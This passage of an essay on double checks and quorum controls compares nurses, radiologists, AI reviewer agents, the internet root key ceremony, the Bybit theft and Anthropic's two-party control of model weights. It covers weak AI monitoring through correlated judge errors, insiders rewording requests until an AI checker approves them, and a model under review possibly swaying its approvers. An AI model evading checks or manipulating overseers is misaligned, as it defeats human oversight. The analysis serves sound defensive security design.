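Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs caught more errors overall than nurses working alone. But the pairs missed 22% of errors, about twice the 11% expected if each nurse misses 33.7% and their misses are unrelated. In the earlier correlation formula, this corresponds to an r of about 0.49, almost exactly the level that the nuclear engineers' THERP handbook calls high dependence. Some errors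 are probably hard for anyone to spot, and some nurses probably tried less hard with a partner.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the researchers saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but a study of that size could easily miss a change in very rare, catastrophic ones. The case for dropping the check is weaker for an AI company, which mostly wants a second person to prevent catastrophes such as the theft of a model.

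### Why second checkers miss things

Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Deference can also stop a nurse from acting on a doubt they have already voiced. In some of the 43 pairs, a nurse who was worried about the dose said so, and the checking colleague wrongly reassured or hurried them. An engineer reviewing a request from the head of research is in a similar position.

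Checking also becomes automatic when people do it often. The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and each double check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. AI companies should expect the same from staff who approve dozens of code changes a day, but less so from staff who approve rare requests to copy model weights.

Finally, each checker may rely on the other. They may put less effort into a shared task (social loafing), or neither may feel responsible for the outcome (diffusion of responsibility). In the 2026 trial, early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when working alone than as the first checker in a pair. This may explain why their pairs did no better than one nurse, since the second checker has to make up for the first one's reduced effort before adding anything.

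Telling people to be careful is a weak remedy, but specific instructions can help. In an experiment on checklists, adding an instruction to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague all led nurses to skip checks or do them badly. They recommend keeping the double-check requirement for higher-risk situations and giving staff enough time for it. They also warn that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent. An approval log at an AI company has the same limitation. A reviewer of a prompt change could leave some evidence of independent thought by reading the new text and writing down what it will do before seeing the author's explanation.

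### AI in breast cancer screening

An AI checker doesn't get tired and is available at night. The best evidence that AI can take over some of a second checker's work comes from breast cancer screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI.

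Breast cancer screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The remaining cancers were found between screening rounds or within two years. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% probably overstates how many dangerous cancers the AI method caught that radiologists would have missed. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening (338 against 262) but only 11 fewer afterwards (82 against 93), and the difference of 11 was not statistically significant. Radiologists may have found many of the extra cancers at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Even so, the AI method did at least as well as two radiologists with much less human work.

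The AI guided the radiologists' checks, however, rather than acting as an independent second checker. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), it first scored each mammogram for risk. Low-risk images went to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. This worked because the AI's advice was good on average. The trial tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

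Priming is most harmful when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested rating. They were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% to 46% of the time, depending on experience, when it was wrong. A company that shows an AI's verdict to a human approver should expect the approver to miss many of the AI's mistakes.

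*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists could not see the AI's result. A mammogram that the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 9% more.

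People can still catch an AI's errors if they have information it lacks. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* studied an AI used as an extra reader. The AI sent 1,345 cases back for another look, and senior readers dismissed more than half of them after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. An approver at an AI company could similarly look at the requester's project and past requests as well as the text the AI has already judged.

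### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

AIs may come to write and review much of the work at an AI company, passing it from one to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single AI agent, a model that carries out a task with tools. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

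In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and much smaller for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team safe on one task will be safe on another.

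Adding a reviewer did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager approve each piece of work. They also told reviewers to look for dangers in the system as a whole. Agents in teams still tended to stay within their own assignments. Compared with single agents, they tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. This is an association, and the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. The link was weaker on the news task.

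In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, and one programmer agent became safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level of safety. It also helped on the news task, though for one model it closed only part of the gap.

Giving someone clear responsibility for safety makes sense for human teams too. But a safety lead who can change any file is a single control point, so the lead's own changes should still need a second approval.

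### What a panel of AI checkers is worth

All the agents in each of those teams used the same model, so they may have shared blind spots as well as a reluctance to act. Using several different models as checkers helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges, models that assess other models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

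Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1/r, or just under five. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if the judges were independent. Those 51 items matter more than the average to a company that relies on at least one checker objecting.

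*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Using a checker from a different developer therefore helps, but it does not guarantee that the checker's errors will be independent. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models used as judges, including those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A company that uses its own model to approve that model's work gets a weaker check than the model's accuracy alone would suggest.

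### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

The nurses, radiologists and AI agents in these studies were all trying to do the job correctly, so the rates at which checkers caught their errors are probably too optimistic for sabotage. A nurse who misreads a patient's weight does not hide the chart, but an insider who wants the model weights will make the request when the approver is busy and give a plausible reason for it. Having the second checker work independently helps against both honest errors and sabotage, provided that the insider has not also falsified what that checker reads.

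Unlike a colleague, an AI checker can't be bribed or threatened through its family. But an insider with access to the same model can privately reword a harmful request until the model approves it. If every approval goes through that model, the same wording may work repeatedly. The company can make this harder by keeping the checker's exact instructions secret, logging failed attempts and requiring a person to also approve the most dangerous requests.

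People who submit requests should not be able to edit the AI checker's system prompt, for the same reason that engineers should not choose their own approvers.

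## Shared keys: the internet's root key and the Bybit theft

A quorum rule, such as the two votes out of five needed for a Minuteman launch, lets a group act when some keyholders are absent. Since 2010 a quorum has guarded the key at the top of the internet's naming system. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit also relied on a quorum, but thieves still took about $1.5 billion from it in February 2025.

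### Splitting a secret

The simplest way to protect a secret key is to keep the only copy in one well-guarded place, but then a single fire or death can make it unrecoverable. Spare copies solve that problem but give thieves more places to look. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a key into n pieces so that any k of them restore it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

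Sharing control with ordinary locks is practical only for very small groups. Suppose 11 scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Each group of five needs a different lock that none of its members can open, and there are 462 such groups. The cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's method gives each person a single point on a graph. If the secret is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it, a dealer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One holder alone can draw lines through their point at any slope, so they cannot tell which crossing is the right one. For a quorum of three, the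 dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

With ordinary whole numbers, a lone holder could learn a little about the secret. Someone who held (1, 10) and knew that the dealer used only positive whole slopes could rule out every secret above 9. Shamir prevents this by replacing each result with its remainder after division by a large prime. Every possible secret then fits the holder's point equally well.

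The mathematics cannot stop a company from giving one person too many shares. Shamir describes a scheme for signing cheques in which any three shares are enough and the company's president holds three, so the president can sign alone. An auditor needs to know how many shares each person holds as well as how many the scheme requires. The whole key also exists briefly whenever people use it. In Shamir's example, a machine combines three executives' cards, signs the cheque and destroys its temporary copy of the key. An insider who controlled that machine could copy the key without holding any shares.

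### The root key ceremony

The Domain Name System converts names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. A security extension adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts from one root key, and someone who secretly held that key could make forged answers look genuine. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the key through its technical arm, IANA.

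The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. They meet about four times a year to sign the working keys that Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the system, uses day to day.

Each site has its own seven officers, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremonies can serve. The current Virginia officers come from seven countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, was one of the first officers.

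Each officer brings a physical key that opens a safe deposit box containing a smart card. The boxes are in one safe and the signing devices in another, and a different employee opens each safe. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* describes the other participants. An administrator carries out a written script, a witness records any departure from it, and an outside auditor watches. Staff may not be alone in the secure rooms. Three officers' cards go into a signing device one at a time, and the device then signs the new working keys.

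The cards all have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN adds no secrecy. The protection comes from the locked boxes, the tamper-evident bags and the people watching. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes checking the bags' seals and serial numbers.

IANA broadcasts each ceremony live. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* lists the materials it published after the ceremony on 12 November 2026: the proposed script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, the computer's logs and the software. So an engineer with no connection to ICANN can check the procedure line by line.

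Another seven volunteers hold cards for use after a disaster. Any five of them can together restore the key that decrypts the root key's backups. This is the kind of secret sharing Shamir described. The officers' quorum of three works differently because the device already contains the complete root key but won't operate without three cards.

A determined group of employees might still get past the officers by force. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) mentions that staff had already drilled open the boxes of two representatives who resigned. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, explains that the design mainly guards against unnoticed access, because ICANN can replace a key it knows someone has misused. An AI company has no such remedy for stolen model weights, so it needs stronger barriers against the theft itself.

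IANA (2026) reports that auditors have found no exceptions in their annual review of the root key for 16 years in a row. That is a much better record than the NSA's, but an audit shows only that staff follow the procedure, not how well the procedure would withstand a capable attacker.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff at El Segundo tried to replace the lock on a safe, but the bolt did not move even though the lock accepted the combination. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off some of the lock's defences against burglars. Meanwhile, staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the ceremony. It took place four days late, the first such delay in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

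The delay did not interrupt the naming system, because the ceremony produces signatures well before anyone needs them. ICANN also had a duplicate site in Virginia. The quorum allowed for absent officers, but all the officers at El Segundo needed the same safe door to open.

Two months later the equipment worked, but the officers could not travel because of the pandemic. IANA had spread them around the world to make collusion harder, and Davies called this dispersal "your worst enemy" when recovering from a pandemic. The options included drilling open the deposit boxes and, as a last resort, leaving the root unsigned.

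IANA had four officers send their box keys, wrapped and sealed in tamper-evident bags, to four different employees in Los Angeles. Seven staff members entered the building while the officers watched by video and could object. The staff signed nine months of material instead of three, so nobody would need to meet again that year. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says its board approved the plan.

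When IANA first listed the possibilities, Myasoedov (2020) objected on its mailing list that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the system. The objection was reasonable, because while the bags were in Los Angeles, ICANN's own employees had everything they needed to use the key, which the rule about outsiders exists to prevent. However, opening a bag early would have left evidence, and the officers could see the condition of their keys on the broadcast.

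The emergency plan was sound but came late. Davies acknowledged that the design allowed for a ceremony without enough officers, but that ICANN had not clearly defined when one could be held. An AI company should define when its quorum can be bypassed before an emergency occurs, since people who want to avoid the quorum have a reason to declare one.

### Replacing the key

IANA generated the latest root key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025 so that computers would have time to add it to their trusted keys. The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

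This was only the second change since 2010. The old key remains trusted until IANA revokes it, planned for 11 January 2027. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets out a plan to change the key every three years and to publish each new one about two years before its first use. If someone stole the active key, IANA could switch early to a replacement that computers already trusted.

### How many holders to require

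A larger quorum is harder to misuse but easier to block. Suppose each of seven holders is corrupt with probability p = 0.01 and absent with probability a = 0.1, and that all these events are independent. The numbers are illustrative. Misuse requires at least k corrupt holders, and a shortage occurs when at least 8 − k are absent:

P(misuse) = Σ C(7, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(7 − i), for i from k to 7

P(blocked) = Σ C(7, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(7 − i), for i from 8 − k to 7

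Here C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven.

| Holders required | Chance of misuse | Chance of being blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 7 | 6.8% | 0.00001% |
| 2 of 7 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00003% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | about 1 in 480 million | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 52% |

Requiring three holders instead of one makes misuse about 2,000 times less likely, and the group can still act almost every time. Requiring all seven makes the chance of misuse negligible, but more than half the time the group would be unable to act.

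The 0.02% figure assumes that all seven holders are on call. IANA tries to bring at least four officers to each ceremony. If it invited only three and each failed to appear 10% of the time, 27% of ceremonies would have too few officers. With four invited, about 5% would.

Holders can also block an action on purpose. If an action needs three of seven holders, it takes five refusals to block it, but if it needs all seven, each holder has a veto. Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyse a group. A company might still want a small minority to be able to block some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. If that needs five of seven holders, any three can prevent it.

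The pandemic showed how badly the assumption that keyholders will be absent independently of one another can fail, since one event kept nearly everyone from traveling. The Bybit theft showed that the same assumption can fail for misuse, even when none of the signers is corrupt.

### Bybit: several signatures on one falsehood

Bybit kept customers' cryptocurrency in a "cold" wallet, which is offline for safety. On 21 February 2025 its staff began what looked like a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet, which is online and easier to use. At least three signers had to approve the transfer, each with their own key. The staff used Safe{Wallet}, an outside company's product, to prepare and display it.

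The signers approved what looked like an ordinary transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that attackers had altered the display, and that what the signers actually authorised led to the loss of the wallet's funds. The attackers took 401,347 ether, a cryptocurrency, along with other assets. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* puts the total at about $1.5 billion and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea.

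Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. In a livestream two hours after the theft, he said that all the signers had seen the same falsified screen, which showed the correct address (CertiK, *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*). Investigators from the security firm Sygnia later concluded that the attackers had apparently taken over a developer's computer at the wallet supplier and planted software aimed at Bybit's signers (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*). Bybit had split the authority to sign among several people, but one developer's machine at another company let the attackers control what every signer saw.

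This was a common-cause failure, and extra signers offer little protection against one. Let c be the probability that a single deception fools everyone. The total risk is then:

P(loss) = c + (1 − c) × P(misuse)

If c is 0.001, a quorum of three has a total risk of about 0.103%, about 30 times the figure in the table. Requiring all seven lowers the risk by only about a thirtieth, to 0.1%, and leaves the company with a 52% chance of being unable to act.

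Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multiple signatures no longer guarantee security if someone can compromise the signers. They never guaranteed it, but they still protect against a single corrupt employee or stolen key. Bybit lacked an effective second source of information. According to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers could have checked the transaction on their hardware devices but approved it without verifying the full details there. The signers are not solely to blame, because transaction details can be hard to read and, as with the nurses' double checks, a comparison that almost always finds no error soon becomes automatic.

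The root key policy deals with this problem more directly. Before ICANN signs Verisign's working keys, it must verify them either through a mathematical link to the previous set or by contacting recognised Verisign representatives through a separate channel. A false screen at the ceremony would then have to match information from another source.

### When approvers share an AI briefing

An AI company could repeat Bybit's mistake even without a hacker. Suppose five executives must approve a model's release, and each asks the company's own AI system to summarise 400 pages of safety tests. If the summary leaves out a failed test, all five may approve in good faith, because they all relied on the same system to read the results.

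Asking each executive to write a separate opinion would not fix this, because the opinions would rest on the same summary. At least one approver should read the original results of the most serious tests, and another should hear directly from the people who ran them. A summary from a different developer's model would help somewhat, although different models often make the same mistakes. Independent sources matter even more if the AI system has a stake in the decision and might try to persuade the approvers, for example when it is the model under review.

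The approvers also need to know that the model being released is the one they assessed. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Each approver should compare the hash in the test report with one computed on a separate machine just before release. If the approval page supplies both hashes, whoever controls that page can make them match.

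The company could test the arrangement by planting an error in the shared summary and seeing whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the company should change where the approvers get their information before adding more approvers.

### Starting and stopping

A quorum suits acts that are rare, hard to undo and able to wait. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, since the company cannot recall the copies. A five-of-seven rule would be reasonable for this, since a 2.6% chance of having too few keyholders available usually means only that the release is delayed until another is free. A quorum also suits removing a safeguard, because the harm may begin before anyone notices. Changing the list of keyholders or the number required should need a quorum too.

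The keyholders should not all report to the same executive, so the root key's rule about outsiders is worth copying. Ordinary prompt edits and code changes happen too often for a ceremony, and a single competent reviewer is more practical.

In an emergency, any one of several trained people on duty should be able to shut a model down without waiting for a quorum. A quorum of three looks almost as dependable as a single holder in the table, which leaves out the time needed to wake three people, explain the problem and get their approval. A model that is attacking other computers or helping someone build a weapon can do great harm in that time.

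Letting any one of seven people stop the model alone raises the risk of needless shutdowns. The table's 6.8% is then the chance that at least one of them is corrupt and could stop the model out of spite or for a bribe. An honest person might also stop it because of a false alarm. These shutdowns are reversible, but the outage could hurt customers who depend on the model, such as hospitals. Keeping an older, well-tested model ready to take over would reduce that harm.

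Turning the model back on should require a quorum. Otherwise, the next person on duty could restart it because customers were complaining, before anyone had found out what had gone wrong. Similarly, if a system prompt is faulty, one person should be able to restore the last approved version at once, because a reviewer has already accepted it, but any new wording should go through review.

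## Access to model weights at AI companies

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve anyone's access to its model weights. It has also said that its security is not designed to stop some employees, including everyone who can request that access.

### What a thief gains

Many of the safeguards on a commercial model are separate programs that run alongside it. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Fable has broader filters that block dangerous requests, while only invited organisations can use Mythos. Someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filters or the need for an invitation.

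Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests. That training is part of the weights, but a thief could probably undo it with further training. Anthropic is most worried about chemical, biological and similar weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The experts it consulted thought a model would mainly help with long projects that need repeated exchanges. Anthropic can look for such exchanges on its own servers and cut the user off, but it cannot see how a thief uses a stolen model.

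Stealing model weights also becomes relatively more attractive as a company restricts other ways to access its models. Anthropic now checks customers more carefully and makes it harder to train rival models on Claude's answers, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic itself says each of these steps has this effect.

### Two-party control, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule that out. The security part of ASL-3 added more than 100 controls, including two-party control over the model weights.

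Suppose an engineer needs to work directly with a model's weights. The engineer first logs in with a physical security key, a small device they must have with them. They then write a justification, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The access expires automatically after a limited period.

Requiring a physical key stops a thief who has only a password. Requiring a justification gives the approver something to question and leaves a record. Making access expire reduces the number of accounts worth stealing at any moment. An engineer who needs the weights for eight hours a month would have access about 1% of the time, so a hacker who broke into the account on a random day probably couldn't use it to reach the weights.

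Anthropic says the system makes it less likely that the compromise of any one account will expose the weights. That claim is mainly about hackers. A disloyal engineer is harder to stop, because they have a genuine key and know what a normal justification looks like. Anthropic does not say in its description who can approve a request, whether the approver must understand the work, or how often approvers refuse. The Air Force's rule for nuclear weapons did require each person to be able to recognise when the other was doing something wrong.

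### Slowing the copy down

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights, a control it regards as more experimental. The company describes the weights as several terabytes in size, so sending them out over a slow connection would take a long time.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them out in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, about 18 days at 10 megabits per second, or about six months at one megabit per second. These speeds are illustrative, but they show how limiting the transfer rate can give security staff time to notice. Staff also need to add up how much data has left over weeks or months, because a patient thief could stay under any hourly alarm.

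Unlike two-party control, the limit on outbound data still works after an insider has fooled the approver. It cannot be zero, because a server has to send data out to answer customers. Anthropic called its 2025 limits preliminary and expected them eventually to be low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult. Whoever can raise the limit also needs watching, for the same reason as O'Hara in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, who could change the list of permitted users.

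An insider might also rewrite the software that enforces these rules, so Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects the weights. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can submit one under a colleague's name. Particular teams are responsible for the most critical parts of this code.

Claude was already helping to review routine code changes in 2025. By August 2026 it was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that people no longer do most of the code reviews either. If so, Claude models are often checking the work of other Claude models, and the research on AI judges suggests they will share some blind spots.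 The code that guards the weights is a good place to keep a human reviewer.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

The ASL-3 standard comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, distinguished two kinds of insider:

- A **basic** insider has neither lasting nor temporary access to systems that process model weights.
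- A **sophisticated** insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a foreign state, out of scope. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. A recruiter who is an expert hacker therefore counts as basic, while a careless engineer who can request the weights counts as sophisticated. The definitions also overlap, since an engineer who can request access but has none today fits both, though Anthropic presumably means to class that person as sophisticated.

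Two-party control therefore applies mostly to people whom the standard does not claim to stop. It still protects against an outsider who takes over such a person's account. It might well stop a lone disloyal engineer too, but Anthropic does not promise this.

The previous version of the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for widening the exclusion. For weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought this more likely to come from a jailbreak (wording requests to get past the safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. For models that can automate AI research, the company feared sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

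Anthropic made the change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under the standard, so the timing looked convenient. The argument about jailbreaks is partly reasonable, because a jailbreak is free to share and running stolen weights takes expensive hardware. But a thief can publish or sell the weights, so one theft can give many people a model without safeguards.

The number of capable employees depends on whom the definition covers. Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, whose staff can physically reach the machines. One critic estimated that the definition might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included these staff, although readers he had asked assumed 50 to 100. He also pointed out that the standard promised protection against corporate espionage, while this reading would exclude executives at some of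 Anthropic's competitors. An Anthropic employee replied that everyone with authorised access forms a natural category, and that the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. The employee agreed to push for a clearer definition.

The size of the group matters a great deal. This table uses the earlier illustrative assumption that one person in a thousand is willing to misuse their access:

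| People who can reach the weights | Chance that at least one is bad | Chance that at least two are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% |

Requiring two people cuts the risk to about a fortieth in a group of 50, but leaves more than two-thirds of it in a group of 2,000. Two bad employees would still have to approve each other's requests, which a company can make harder by having software pick the approver at random. If exactly two of 2,000 people were bad, the software would assign one's request to the other about one time in 2,000. But a randomly chosen approver may know too little about the project to judge the request, so it would be better to pick at random from a smaller pool of people who understand the work.

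### RAND's five security levels

Companies often describe their security using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
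| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

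RAND thought that no company could reach SL5 without help from national security agencies. Its more immediate advice was to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access them, and set up insider threat programmes. The table above supports RAND's emphasis on limiting the number of people with access. Cutting the group from 1,000 people to 100 reduces the chance that it includes at least two bad employees from 26% to under 0.5%, which no realistic improvement in vetting could match.

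Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are easy to confuse, but they treat insiders differently. RAND included insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, while Anthropic excludes the insiders with the most access from those ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic discussed two-party control for weights in a July 2023 post, before RAND did. RAND's main contribution was a common scale that lets outsiders compare a company's security with the attackers it faces.

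### The exclusion in 2026

When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a shorter one that no longer sets out a detailed standard for each level, though the company still uses the ASL labels for its existing protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, kept the exclusion, saying that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than the company had yet made. That was franker than its 2025 explanation that the risk did not warrant such protection.

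The February report lists ten main controls on the weights, including two-party control and the limits on outgoing data. Some of the others also hinder an insider. Systems that hold weights accept logins only from approved company devices, and users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Technical restrictions stop anyone from saving the weights to storage outside the company's secure area.

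Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) counts weight security among the measures that can block a harmful act rather than detect it afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, the report still includes the ten controls and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such insiders and the most capable states. It attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted them and did not reveal which six, so outsiders cannot tell how many exceptions two-party control has. Mowshowitz objects that this level of security is no longer enough, because Anthropic now has an internal model, known only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

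Anthropic's own recommendations support that objection. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out what the company thinks every frontier developer should do as models improve. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should have security roughly at RAND's SL4 and be able to show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", up to and including the chief executive, could not do much more to cause a catastrophe.

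In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached this threshold, based on expected progress rather than what current models have done. Its recommendation therefore now includes protecting the weights from employees whom its own security does not guard against. Anthropic has not broken a promise, since it says in the policy that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally while competitors ignore them. But it can no longer argue, as it did in 2025, that its models do not warrant protection from these employees.

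On its own, the company plans to collect records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff and models. This could detect a slow theft but might not stop a quick one.

Anthropic's openness with its own staff creates another security risk. It promises to show the full, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. But the full August report also describes simple ways to turn off some of the company's internal monitoring. If one person in a thousand is malicious, a group of 200 has about an 18% chance of including at least one. Anthropic could keep most of the benefit by moving those few technical details into a separate document with fewer readers.

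### What other companies publish

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, says the company protects its weights with access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, and has an insider-risk programme. It does not describe a procedure for approving access in as much detail as Anthropic does. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for models that could substantially help people build biological weapons, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. These are targets for particular capabilities, so they do not show how secure Google's weights are today.

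xAI's 2025 risk framework says its security is sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its models, but gives outsiders little with which to check this. Companies that publish their weights, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, have no need to guard a model after its release. For them, the important control is over who can decide to publish, and over the weights of models they have not yet released.

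Anthropic discloses the most about the approval step and, unusually, states plainly which insiders it cannot stop. This openness makes it easier to criticise than its competitors but is not evidence that its weights are less safe. None of these companies publishes how many people can access the weights, the figure an outsider would most need.

### Two engineers

The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between 2022 and 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

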